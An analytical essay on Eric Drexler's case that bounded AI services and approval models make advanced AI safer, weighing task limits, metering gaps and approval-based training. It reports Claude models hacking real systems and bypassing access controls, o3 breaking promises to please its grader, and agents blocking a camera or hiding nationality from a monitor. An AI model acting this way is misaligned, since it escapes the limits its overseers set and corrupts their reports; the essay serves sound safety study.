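# Eric Drexler's safety case for bounded AI services and predictive models of human concerns

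## What was Drexler arguing, and against what?

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is Eric Drexler's model of how artificial intelligence could match and then exceed human ability at every kind of work without anyone building a single machine that pursues its own goals. Drexler is an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described advanced AI as a growing collection of services. One system translates, another designs spacecraft, and others build new systems when people ask for them. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at the University of Oxford, published the work as a technical report.

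*Reframing Superintelligence* began as a series of Google Docs that Drexler shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in reply to discussions among AI safety researchers. He describes them as widely read, though Wei Dai, who saw the drafts, recalled in a comment on Rohin Shah's summary of the report that they circulated "semi-privately" and that Drexler apparently did not want their existence known. The report still reads like a collection. Its forty sections overlap, and Drexler apologises in the preface for terms that shift between them.

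Drexler had some of these ideas by around 1990, when he discussed AI safety with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who had chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write the ideas up. Drexler (2018), in a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, attributed the delay to "decades of procrastination". He finally wrote them up because the gap between theory and practice was widening. Theorists equated advanced AI with powerful agents, while developers were building AI that translated text, recognised faces and played Go.

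### The machine with a goal

Writers on AI risk had based much of their thinking on the work of I. J. Good, a British mathematician. In the 1960s, Good imagined a machine that could surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". Later accounts usually describe the explosion as happening within a single system, which improves itself while acting on the world in pursuit of some goal. Drexler calls such a system an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent.

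Two claims explain why people fear it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worked across the hall from Drexler in Oxford, set out both in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends, which doesn't imply wisdom or kindness. A machine could outthink every human and have no goal except to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

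Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals favour the same subgoals. A machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi without end would have reason to acquire more computers, because they would let it calculate more digits, and to stay switched on, because otherwise it would stop calculating. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would have the same two subgoals. Bostrom adds three more: keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, and developing better technology. Such a machine would endanger people even without malice, because they might interfere and because their bodies and their planet are raw material.

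Drexler disputes neither claim, and he uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that instrumental convergence applies to fewer systems. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, a high level can serve a small one. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and a more intelligent version would translate the sentence better without acquiring a larger goal. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes an agent whose goal extends some way into the future, which the translation system's goal does not.

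This is a good point, but the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible in principle. Bostrom notes that it doesn't guarantee that engineers could easily give a superintelligent system the goal they intended. So Drexler still needs separate reasons to think that developers can build systems with small goals and will want to.

A goal that looks small can also give an agent reason to keep acquiring resources. Around 1990, Minsky pointed out to Drexler that a machine told to play the best possible game of chess might turn every resource within reach into chess-playing hardware. Bostrom gives a similar example in a footnote, where an agent that must make just 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check and recheck that it had made 32. Each check adds almost nothing, but the agent would still have reason to continue if using resources had no downside and it had no better use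 for its time. A safe task therefore needs limits on time and resources as well as a modest aim.

### Services in place of an agent

In Drexler's sense, a service is a task that an AI system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His favourite example is translation, which he described to his London audience as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. The job ends once the translated text is delivered. A superb translator would have to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human psychology, but he sees no reason why that knowledge should turn it into an agent.

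No translation service is generally intelligent, but the whole collection of services is general because one of them develops new services. As Drexler put it, the C in CAIS, which stands for "comprehensive", "does the work of the G in AGI". Suppose a hospital wants software that reads a new kind of scan. One system asks the doctors what they need, another proposes designs, others train and test the candidates, and the hospital receives a finished product. When the next client wants something that nobody has built, the process runs again. No single system can do everything, and none has to rewrite itself, but together they can take on whatever task a client brings.

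Drexler argues that the same arrangement would produce an intelligence explosion. Advances in AI will let people gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research, and each improvement will speed up the next. Inventing training methods, searching for better network designs and designing chips are separate jobs, and none of them requires a system that can do all the others. Improvement would happen faster than it does now, but still across a whole field of research.

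Much of Drexler's argument depends on separating learning from performance. He asks the reader to imagine a brilliant scientist who takes a drug that prevents new long-term memories but can still solve hard problems. Similarly, developers can train a system, stop the training, and release a fixed version that behaves as it did in testing. Shah thought this missed the main worry about agents, which concerns systems that keep learning or planning while in use. He was right that freezing a system's software does not remove that worry, because a fixed program with writable memory can still make long plans.

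Drexler argues that a collection of AI services need not be an AGI agent, because a group of agents, each with its own goal, need not behave as though the group had one. Developers can have one system propose plans and another criticize them, and a client can consult either without the other. This establishes that a system of services can avoid acting as a single agent, but not that every such system will.

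Drexler's model still includes agents, a term he applies loosely to any system that is best thought of as directed toward goals, and that plans and interacts with the world. Self-driving cars are agents in this sense, and he accepts them. Agents in his model are products, some of them very useful, and the process that makes them does not have to be an agent. The same process could produce a full AGI agent, but he claims there would be little reason to make one, because the services would already supply whatever the agent could. Shah doubted that. He expected a single AGI agent, once people could make one, to outperform the services at most tasks.

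### Three arguments for safety

Drexler's safety case is a set of informal arguments, spread over many sections, about kinds of systems that mostly did not exist in 2019. It is not a "safety case" in the sense used in industries such as nuclear power, where the term means a formal document that presents a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A regulator can examine that document and reject it.

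Drexler's case rests mainly on three arguments. The first is that a system built to finish a limited job, in limited time and with limited resources, gains nothing by seizing power or protecting itself. The second is that a model trained to predict whether people would approve of an action can guide other AI systems without having goals of its own. The third is that ordinary software practices, such as building from separate parts and testing before release, also make very powerful AI safer.

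Task limits, approval models and engineering practice depend on one another, so a serious weakness in one is a problem for the other two. An approval model is itself a service with a limited task, so if task limits fail to keep powerful systems harmless, they fail for the approval model as well. Task limits also need approval models, because Drexler wants developers to penalise a system for side effects that matter to people, and he proposes using approval models to predict which side effects those are. Both ideas rely on engineering practice, since a limit is of little use unless developers set it, test it and keep the released product from drifting past it. Engineering practice relies on task limits in turn, because testing works best on a product with a well-defined job.

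### What Drexler advises, and what he concedes

Drexler makes two kinds of claim about AI services, and evidence for one doesn't support the other. He uses the services model to describe how people develop AI and where that development is heading. He also advises developers to keep to this pattern, arguing that it is safer. He calls the match between the description and the advice fortunate, since developers will adopt safety measures more readily if the measures fit the direction the field is already taking.

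This is a real attraction, but it makes the advice depend on the description staying accurate. If the most profitable AI turns out to be one broad system, developers could still choose to build narrower services, but they would give up some profit. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues for building a society of specialist systems instead of pursuing AGI by scale. It argues that such a society might have many of the useful properties of AGI if the specialists cover enough domains and the system can resolve conflicts between them. The idea is close to Drexler's, but the paper presents it as an alternative to what the field is doing, which suggests that his description has become less accurate.

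Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. A developer could give a service a longer memory, then a longer planning horizon, then wider access to the internet, and it would not obviously stop being a service at any step. Theoretical work since then has not established a clear line. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still lists among its open research questions how to model advanced AI that is myopic, meaning concerned only with the short term, or that is not an agent.

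Services would also make AGI agents easier to build. Drexler thinks somebody will probably build one unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that powerful services will arrive first and give defenders time to prepare. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Dai asked where this time would come from, since someone could put an AGI agent together out of services as soon as the services were good enough. Shah suggested that Drexler would not expect such an agent to be much more capable than the services around it. Dai replied by asking why Drexler then spends a whole section on special defences against it. Dai's argument is stronger. The more that services help people build agents, the less time defenders have to prepare, and Drexler doesn't estimate how much time they would have.

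Drexler also considers deliberate misuse and recklessness. He imagines somebody giving a learning system full access to the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. The system might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid to cause the fall. AI can also do harm without anyone intending it. Companies already use it to make games more addictive, for example, and Drexler thinks problems like this, where the people harmed welcome the product, may prove intractable.

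Services could combine in harmful ways even if nobody misuses them. Drexler accepts that closely coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that no developer planned, just as evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors without any designer intending it. He expects small cases to be routine, and expects researchers to learn from them before large ones occur. But he has no test for telling in advance which combinations are dangerous. He calls for further study of that problem, drawing on the agent-centred models whose dominance he set out to challenge.

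## Does limiting a task's scope, time and resources make a powerful AI safer?

Optimisation means adjusting a system until it scores as well as possible on some measure. Drexler argues that strong optimisation for a limited task can make a system narrower and safer. Writers on AI risk tend to see optimisation as a source of danger, because a system that searches harder for ways to score well may find stranger ones.

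Drexler borrows an analogy from mechanical engineering. A bus will never set a land speed record because its designers gave up speed for seats, so no rule is needed to stop it from racing. In the same way, he expects that an efficient translation program will never plan a route for a car, because that ability would use computing power without improving the translations.

### How costs squeeze out planning

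Drexler wants developers to give the system an objective that counts results only within a certain subject, place and period. Effects that are far away or years off then don't raise its score, so optimisation doesn't steer the system towards them. The system could still cause such effects by accident, so he also wants developers to lower the score for the resources it uses and for side effects that matter to people, which approval models would help to identify. Optimisation then favours less waste and harm as well as higher quality.

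A system that plans how to stay switched on next year is using computing resources on something that can't help it before its job ends. A version that doesn't do this scores slightly better, and the more thoroughly developers optimise, the more reliably they end up with that version. Drexler relies on this optimisation pressure when he says that instrumental convergence doesn't extend to systems with small goals.

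Developers can set the price of computing at whatever level produces the kind of system they want, rather than using the market price. They also don't have to foresee particular dangers. Devising a harmful scheme takes planning, even if nobody has imagined that scheme before, so a system with little spare capacity for planning is unlikely to devise one. This is the most attractive part of the argument, because a list of forbidden actions covers only the dangers its author imagined.

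### Knowing a lot and doing a little

Tightly limiting what a system knows would also restrict what it can do, but many useful tasks need broad knowledge. Drexler uses translation to show that a system with broad knowledge can still have a narrow task, since translating draws on knowledge of almost every subject. Google had trained one system on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and then trained a single model to handle 12 language pairs. This model had no more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) than a model for one pair, and it performed nearly as well as the best single-pair models. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns inside the multilingual systems, whatever their language, so the systems seem to have learned something about meaning.

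None of this broadened the task. Google's engineers didn't need a formal definition of translation to keep the task narrow, because the examples, scoring and limits on computing defined it well enough.

Translation is an easy case, though, because the system doesn't need to act on the world to translate better, and the client can use the result without giving the system any further powers. Drexler expects a wide range of other tasks to work the same way, but calls how wide that range is "an open question". He also predicts that optimisation will strip out unneeded abilities, but this fits less well now that companies often supply translation from a general model that can also write software.

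### When nobody charges for the resources

Drexler's argument assumes that the penalty for using extra resources outweighs the benefit. Suppose developers score a system on the quality of its work minus 0.1 for every unit of computing it uses. Using ten extra units would improve quality by 0.5 but add a penalty of 1. The score would change by 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the system does better without the extra computing.

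Now suppose the system can take the ten units from somebody else's computers, and the developers' meter doesn't record them. The quality and the computing are the same as before, but the plan now changes the score by 0.5 − 0 = +0.5, so the system does better by adopting it. The argument therefore assumes that developers can deduct points for every resource within the system's reach, including those it has no permission to use. The argument would fail even if the meter recorded four of the ten units, because the plan would still raise the score by 0.1.

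Raising the price doesn't help. At 1 per unit, the plan scores −9.5 without stolen computing, but still scores +0.5 with it. A higher price even increases the incentive to steal, because the system would also save more by moving its ordinary work onto unmetered computers. Stronger optimisation removes waste if the accounts are complete, but it is also more likely to find any gap in them.

Drexler has a partial answer, because his scheme penalises side effects that people care about, including theft. Suppose that developers subtract 5 whenever they catch the system taking someone else's computing. The system then benefits from theft, on average, only if the chance of being caught is below one in ten. A large penalty can therefore work even when detection is unreliable, provided that the system can't learn to avoid being caught.

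Drexler could also reply that the calculation misplaces the effect of limits on time and resources. In his account, these limits matter mostly during development, when they determine which abilities a system ends up with. A translation program doesn't weigh up plans for stealing computers, because nothing in its training rewarded such planning. This reply is strong for translation but much weaker for a system whose job is to write and run software, because finding computers and getting them to do things is part of that job.

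### Deadlines and caps

Drexler relies on limits on time and resources to deal with cases like Minsky's chess machine, which would turn everything within reach into chess-playing hardware. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler several times, doubted that such limits were enough.

Shah had said that an AI service could be rational in the economist's sense, always choosing what best served its objective, as long as the objective was bounded. Ngo asked what such a service would do if it realised that it could seize many more resources. If it held back, it wasn't rational by that standard, and if it went ahead, it seemed "rather unsafe". Shah replied that it would go ahead, but he hoped that no service could seize large amounts of extra resources and put them to good use before reaching its bound. He added that he meant a bound on time, not on how much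 value the service could achieve.

Shah concedes that the service is safe only if there is nothing worth seizing before the deadline. Suppose the chess machine has three minutes to choose a move. Building a factory for chess computers would take too long, but breaking into a data centre that is already running might help. A faster machine could do more in the same three minutes, so a deadline that was safe for one system might be unsafe for its successor.

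Developers could also cap the value of the task, so that quality above 0.9 earns nothing extra. If the system's work already stands at 0.8, stolen computing is then worth at most 0.1 instead of 0.5, and a modest penalty or a small risk of failure might be enough to deter the theft. Without a penalty or risk, the system could still gain by stealing. Even a system that has probably reached the cap may have reason to keep checking, as Bostrom's paperclip-maker did. A quick theft with a small payoff could remain worthwhile under both a deadline and a cap, because the deadline rules out only slow schemes and the cap only makes schemes less rewarding.

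Neither limit restricts what happens after the system has delivered its answer. In a separate discussion with Dai, Shah suggested dividing a long task between two services, one that spends an hour producing a plan and another that carries out the next step. Both are bounded, and Shah thought that together they wouldn't pursue power or self-preservation. Dai asked what would stop the first service, if given the task of curing cancer, from producing a plan that caused human extinction and deceived anyone who might object.

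Shah admitted that he had "said the wrong thing". The dangerous subgoals would be in the plan instead of in the service that wrote it. He still felt this was easier to deal with, though he struggled to explain why. One advantage is that people can read a plan before anyone acts on it. Dai worried that somebody in a hurry would remove that step and have the planner write directly for another machine. To rule out Dai's example, developers would have to limit the plan's effects as well as the time spent writing it.

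### Can a chief executive's job have limits?

Safe limits are of little use if the most valuable work can't be done within them. Drexler thinks "essentially all practical tasks" are bounded or can be. For example, developing a new service involves consulting users, choosing a design, training the system and checking its quality, and each of those jobs has a budget and a deadline.

Ngo predicted that companies would come under pressure to remove people from decision-making. Shah agreed about decisions that need quick reactions, such as those in surgery or combat, but expected people to keep making the important strategic ones. A human chief executive might follow an AI adviser much as Shah followed Google Maps, doing what it suggested after checking that the road wasn't closed. Shah then raised the possibility that companies run by AI chief executives would outcompete the rest. He thought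 the danger was small, because the AI would do most of the thinking even in companies with human chief executives, and a human check would add little delay.

Ngo replied that a check of this kind amounts to letting the AI do as it likes "while the human holds a finger over the stop button". The AI would act as today's chief executive does, and the people would act as the board. He called chief executives the most "maximiser-like" humans. They have a clear measure of success and may do almost anything to improve it, from expanding into new countries to influencing politics. They must also handle events that no job description covers, such as a hurricane hitting a factory.

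Ngo has the better argument about whether the work is bounded. A company can give its chief executive a budget and a five-year contract, but the job consists largely of finding opportunities that nobody listed in advance, and more success is always better. Shah is right that people have considerable control over chief executives today, compared with what they would have over a superintelligent agent. But a board exercises that control by reviewing decisions and being able to dismiss the chief executive, rather than by keeping the job small. This gets harder if the directors can't follow the reasoning behind a decision.

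Shah accepted that an AI chief executive would be risky, but he thought the risk was very different from that of a machine maximising some long-term goal. Drexler says that broad knowledge applied to "unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations" could create enormous risks. In his model, a company would buy market forecasts, factory designs and draft strategies as separate services, and people would choose between them. Ngo and Shah agreed that much then depends on how well such work can be divided into pieces.

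### Narrow tasks with wide access

Later experience has supported Drexler's claim that limited tasks needn't produce larger goals more than his claim that they reduce danger. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately run the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, and that a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed both its own operational security and the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

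In a later assessment, Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve the exercises they were given, except in some cases when they tried to abandon the task. They didn't coordinate with other copies or hide what they had done. This is roughly what Drexler would predict about their goals, but the narrow goal didn't keep other people's computers safe. When researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

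Milder cases occurred in more ordinary work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that Anthropic found in its tests and everyday use of Claude. The model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. The last two resemble the calculation above, since the model bypassed a control to reach a resource.

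Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the hacking incidents. Its report gives examples, with some details left out to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems. It doesn't compare systems trained with and without Drexler's penalties on the same task, so it can't show how well those penalties would work. A barrier also differs from a penalty imposed in training, and Drexler could fairly say that his argument concerns systems whose training made such workarounds unrewarding. Even so, the cases show that setting a limit doesn't ensure that a capable system will respect it.

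Anthropic responded by cutting off web access across its internal tests, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Drexler also recommends controls of this kind, which don't depend on what a system has learned to value. But removing web access makes a system less useful for any job that needs the web.

### What varied training rewards

Drexler expects optimisation to remove whatever a task doesn't need, which is easiest to believe when a system trains on one task. Shah was more worried about developers using reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to do whatever scores well, in a very complex environment. This might produce a system that plans far ahead, because doing well in that environment requires it.

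Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes this kind of worry more exact. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked the framework on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking, which means working out what will earn a high score and doing that.

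When a model trains on a thousand kinds of problem, a trick that works on one kind is reinforced only when that kind comes up, while reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader wants, can be reinforced on all of them. With only one kind of problem, the trick no longer has this disadvantage, and it doesn't require the model to reason about the grader. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training was varied enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominated and those where it didn't was close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Making reward-seeking rarer at the start therefore raised the amount of variety needed for it to dominate, but didn't rule that out.

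Reward-seeking would weaken Drexler's argument, even though it isn't the same as seizing power. A system that seeks a high score has reason to look for resources that aren't counted against it, such as unmetered computing.

There is also some evidence about how training selects traits in general. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

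change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is reproductive success and *w̄* is average reproductive success. The covariance in the first part measures how much the trait and reproductive success vary together. The second part covers changes in the trait as it passes from parent to offspring. In AI training, reward takes the place of reproductive success.

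The researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps and tracked three features of its internal activity. Initially, one feature was associated with high reward, one with low reward, and one was neutral. The researchers fixed the trait scores so that only selection could change the average. Each feature's initial link with reward was associated with the direction it moved, though the size and course of the change could differ.

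This matters for Drexler's argument because the equation depends on which traits accompany reward, whether or not they cause it. The pressure to save computing that he describes would remove an unnecessary trait that used a lot of it, but a trait that used little could still spread if it happened to accompany good answers. However, the experiment examined features active during mathematics and didn't test for reward-seeking.

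Direct evidence of reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of its training and used invented documents to teach each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect. Both studies compared less training with more, so neither directly tests whether training on a variety of tasks leads to reward-seeking. If it does, that would support Drexler's advice to train systems for single tasks, but his argument would be less reassuring about models trained on thousands of tasks.

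## Can a model that predicts human approval guide AI without becoming an agent?

Developers who want to penalise harmful side effects can't list them all in advance. Drexler wants approval models to learn what matters to people from the enormous written and filmed record of people reacting to each other's actions.

Drexler draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that AI can learn what people approve of by reading as well as by watching. Russell said that "almost everything ever written down is about people doing things" and about other people's opinions of it. The training material could include news, sitcoms, advice columns, court records, science fiction and moral philosophy. Members of the public could also try to "fool the AI" with difficult hypothetical cases, and each wrong prediction would become a new training example.

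Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Such an agent takes whichever action it expects its overseer to rate most highly, instead of pursuing a goal of its own. But the overseer can rate only a limited number of actions. Drexler suggests that a general approval model could help the agent interpret those ratings in unfamiliar situations.

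### Flagging, ruling out and asking

Safety researchers have worried that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. In Drexler's scheme, one service would propose an experiment, another would predict its consequences, and the approval model would predict how people would react. A model trained on newspapers and court records should easily predict that people would object to kidnapping. It could also flag concerns that designers had overlooked and suggest features that people normally want.

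Drexler expects a model to predict what people will care about more reliably than whether they will approve. If a drug trial offered poor volunteers a very large payment, for example, the model might be confident that people would have strong views but unsure whether they would approve. That combination is the signal to ask a person. Plans that wouldn't concern people go ahead and plans that would appall them are rejected, which leaves human attention for the cases in between.

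Drexler acknowledges that the model predicts only whether people would approve of an outcome described to it, and that predicting the outcome is a separate task. If nobody foresees that a drug will damage patients' livers ten years later, the model will predict approval for the drug. He argues that it can still catch perverse plans, because their harm is part of what the planner intends. This is a good reply to the kidnapping example, provided that the plan describes the kidnapping explicitly and doesn't call it "recruiting".

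People also disagree, and they hold views about one another's preferences. A model trained on centuries of text would learn from many people who approved of things that most readers now condemn, so its developers would have to decide whose approval counts. Drexler thinks the criteria may be fairly simple for a self-driving car but "intractable" for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. That is a large concession, because people would most want a reliable check on those tasks.

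### A fixed function in a larger machine

Drexler's typical predictive model is a fixed function, like his translator. It produces the same prediction from the same description until developers replace the model. Greater knowledge makes its predictions more accurate but doesn't give it a goal to pursue through its answers. A fixed function also can't collude with the planner whose work it checks, because it can't adapt its behaviour to serve another system's goals.

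Some theorists would object that any highly rational system acts as though it were maximising something. They rely on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions must act as though it maximises the expected value of some numerical score. Drexler replies that these conditions are easy to meet. A system that acts only once can't make inconsistent choices, so it meets them regardless of how much it knows, and the theorem doesn't imply that it has plans for the world.

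Rohin Shah considered an approval model that was itself an AGI agent with the goal of predicting as accurately as possible. Such an agent might manipulate people to make their approval easier to predict. He thought an approval service wouldn't do this, because it doesn't search through ways of manipulating anyone.

Shah's answer is convincing for a model that developers train once on a fixed collection of text. It is less convincing if they keep updating the model, and Drexler wants widely used services to learn from their users' criticism and advice. Earlier versions will already have influenced those users. If developers repeatedly keep whichever version best predicts live reactions, they could unintentionally select one that makes reactions more predictable.

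Even a completely passive approval model can be part of an agent. Drexler imagines a car that steers by predicting outcomes and what people would think of them. A program could similarly use a planner, an outcome predictor and an approval model to choose the highest-scoring plan, carry it out, observe what happened and start again. No single part would have a lasting goal, but the whole system would pursue predicted approval for as long as it ran. Drexler's argument therefore answers the worry that the approval model will have aims of its own, but it applies much less to the system whose plans the model scores.

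### Advice that nobody has to take

An AI that only gives advice still affects the world through the people who follow it. Drexler argues that whether it has reason to manipulate them depends on how developers score it. Suppose that a client could receive either of two pieces of advice, and that ignoring the advice is worth 0:

| | Value if followed | Chance of being followed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
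| Advice A | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
| Advice B | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |

An adviser optimised for results picks B, which scores 5.4 to A's 3, while one optimised for the value of its advice if followed picks A, which scores 10 to B's 6.

B can be sensible advice, just as a doctor might recommend a daily walk to a patient who would never join a gym. But if the advisers can change the percentages, the first has a reason to frighten the client into following A. If the client then followed A 80% of the time, the expected result would rise to 8. The second adviser would gain nothing, because it scores A by its result if followed, which is 10 however likely the client is to follow it.

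The second adviser's client does worse, ending up with 3 on average instead of 5.4. Drexler would have the adviser present several options with their costs, benefits and risks, so that a client who would never follow A could choose B.

Developers would also have to measure "value if followed" carefully. A piece of advice might be worth 10 to half of all clients and 2 to the other half, for an average of 6. If the adviser words it so that only the first half follow it, the average among followers rises to 10, although the advice hasn't improved. The score must therefore estimate what would happen if any given client followed the advice, because averaging results only from those who chose to follow it would again give the adviser a reason to influence their choice.

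Drexler doesn't expect the market to favour the second adviser. A company paid whenever a client followed its advice would collect three times as often from B as from A, and more still from flattery. He warns that "advice that maximizes appeal will often be harmful", and compares it to the news stories that attract the most attention, which are often false. His argument shows that developers can remove one incentive to manipulate, but competition may give them a reason to restore it.

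### Learning to please the judge

An approval model that works well for checking individual plans may fail when a planner searches for plans that it will pass. Suppose the model wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand. A person who submits one harmful plan has a 0.1% chance of getting it through. A planner that tries 10,000 of them will find about ten that pass, and if harmful shortcuts also score best on the task, it will choose one of those. Collecting hard cases from the public would remove some of these errors, but a powerful search could find others.

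Training creates a further problem, because a system that learns from a grader's scores may learn to please the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this in OpenAI's o3. A model trying to please its grader behaves identically to one doing what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The team therefore used invented documents to teach versions of o3 what its grader would supposedly reward.

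The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on opposite stories. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another, and in the other set the preferences were reversed. They then measured

gap = (how often the first copy used the first style) − (how often the second copy used it)

A large positive gap means the model's style followed the grader. As a check, the team trained a separate model to please graders and found a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader's preference conflicted with the users'. The method also identified the right target for a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, but it worked less well for one trained to please users.

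They applied the method to four versions of o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. The documents described conflicts between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or fictional European laws. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average, while their responses to conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

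The team also tested a choice that matters more than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When they said the reverse, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The first set of documents didn't teach the late version to lie, since it had broken the promise about as often before it was trained on them. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

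Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. After this training, the average gap in the grader's favour on one coding-style choice rose from 33 points to 86 for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the grader in the documents was an automatic code checker, not a model of human approval. Even so, they expose a weakness in Drexler's proposal. The approval model could remain a harmless fixed function while a system trained on its scores learned to pursue only the scores. Making the model more accurate wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because a system that pursues the scores and one that pursues what they are meant to measure look most alike when the scores are right.

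Developers could avoid some of the danger by keeping the approval model out of training and using it only to check finished plans, so that the planner isn't trained to exploit the model's errors. But Drexler also wants approval models to help set the objectives that systems train on. Developers who want both would at least need a separate model for the final check.

### Approval before the outcome

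Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), with Shah as senior author, tried a different remedy in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which changes how approval enters training. They name Christiano's approval-directed agents as a forerunner.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours actions that lead to high rewards at later steps, even if no human understands why they do. MONA removes those later rewards and adds an overseer's judgement:

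ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's estimate of the action's future usefulness

The system can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only when the overseer can see in advance why they would help. It no longer gains from an early step that secretly sets up a later trick.

The researchers tested this in three artificial settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, which its poor code then passed. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better programs, as judged by tests the model hadn't written. In another setting, a simulated agent had to push one block into a hole. An agent trained with a long planning horizon learned to block the camera watching the hole so that it could score twice,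 while the MONA agent didn't.

In the third setting, a model had to summarise each loan application without mentioning nationality and then decide from the summary alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, and then used the tone to decide. A monitor that penalised references to nationality detected almost nothing. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

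The monitor's penalty probably didn't teach the model to be secretive, even though the model looks like it is learning to evade the monitor. In one run, the researchers reversed the penalty by mistake, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid them. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before they began training it.

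The most useful result for Drexler's purposes is that approval had to depend on whether a step looked sensible beforehand. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the results a frozen model got by finishing the task, the hidden nationality signal returned. An approval model that judges predicted outcomes could meet that condition, but a very good predictor might bring the problem back. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market whose traders notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would then approve the step without knowing why it worked.

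These experiments took approval from narrow sources, such as a language model that rated tests, so they support the training method more than the idea of a broad approval model. MONA also doesn't stop tricks that need only one step, including persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. It can also limit performance. A system that learned only what its overseers could appreciate in advance would struggle to find a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, but thought much more capable ones might need it.

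### Predicting harm instead of approval

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a predictor called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

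The argument that Scientist AI wouldn't be an agent is close to Drexler's. It holds that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have very little ability to act and no goals. Each question would have one correct probability given the theories and data, so a fully trained system would have no freedom to choose an answer for the effects that answer would have.

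They go further than Drexler in considering how a predictor might still influence events. A forecast about an election could change how people vote, and several different forecasts might each come true if published. They propose asking the predictor what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. They also want to train it on a fixed set of data, with no feedback from the world, which would avoid the loop that worried Shah.

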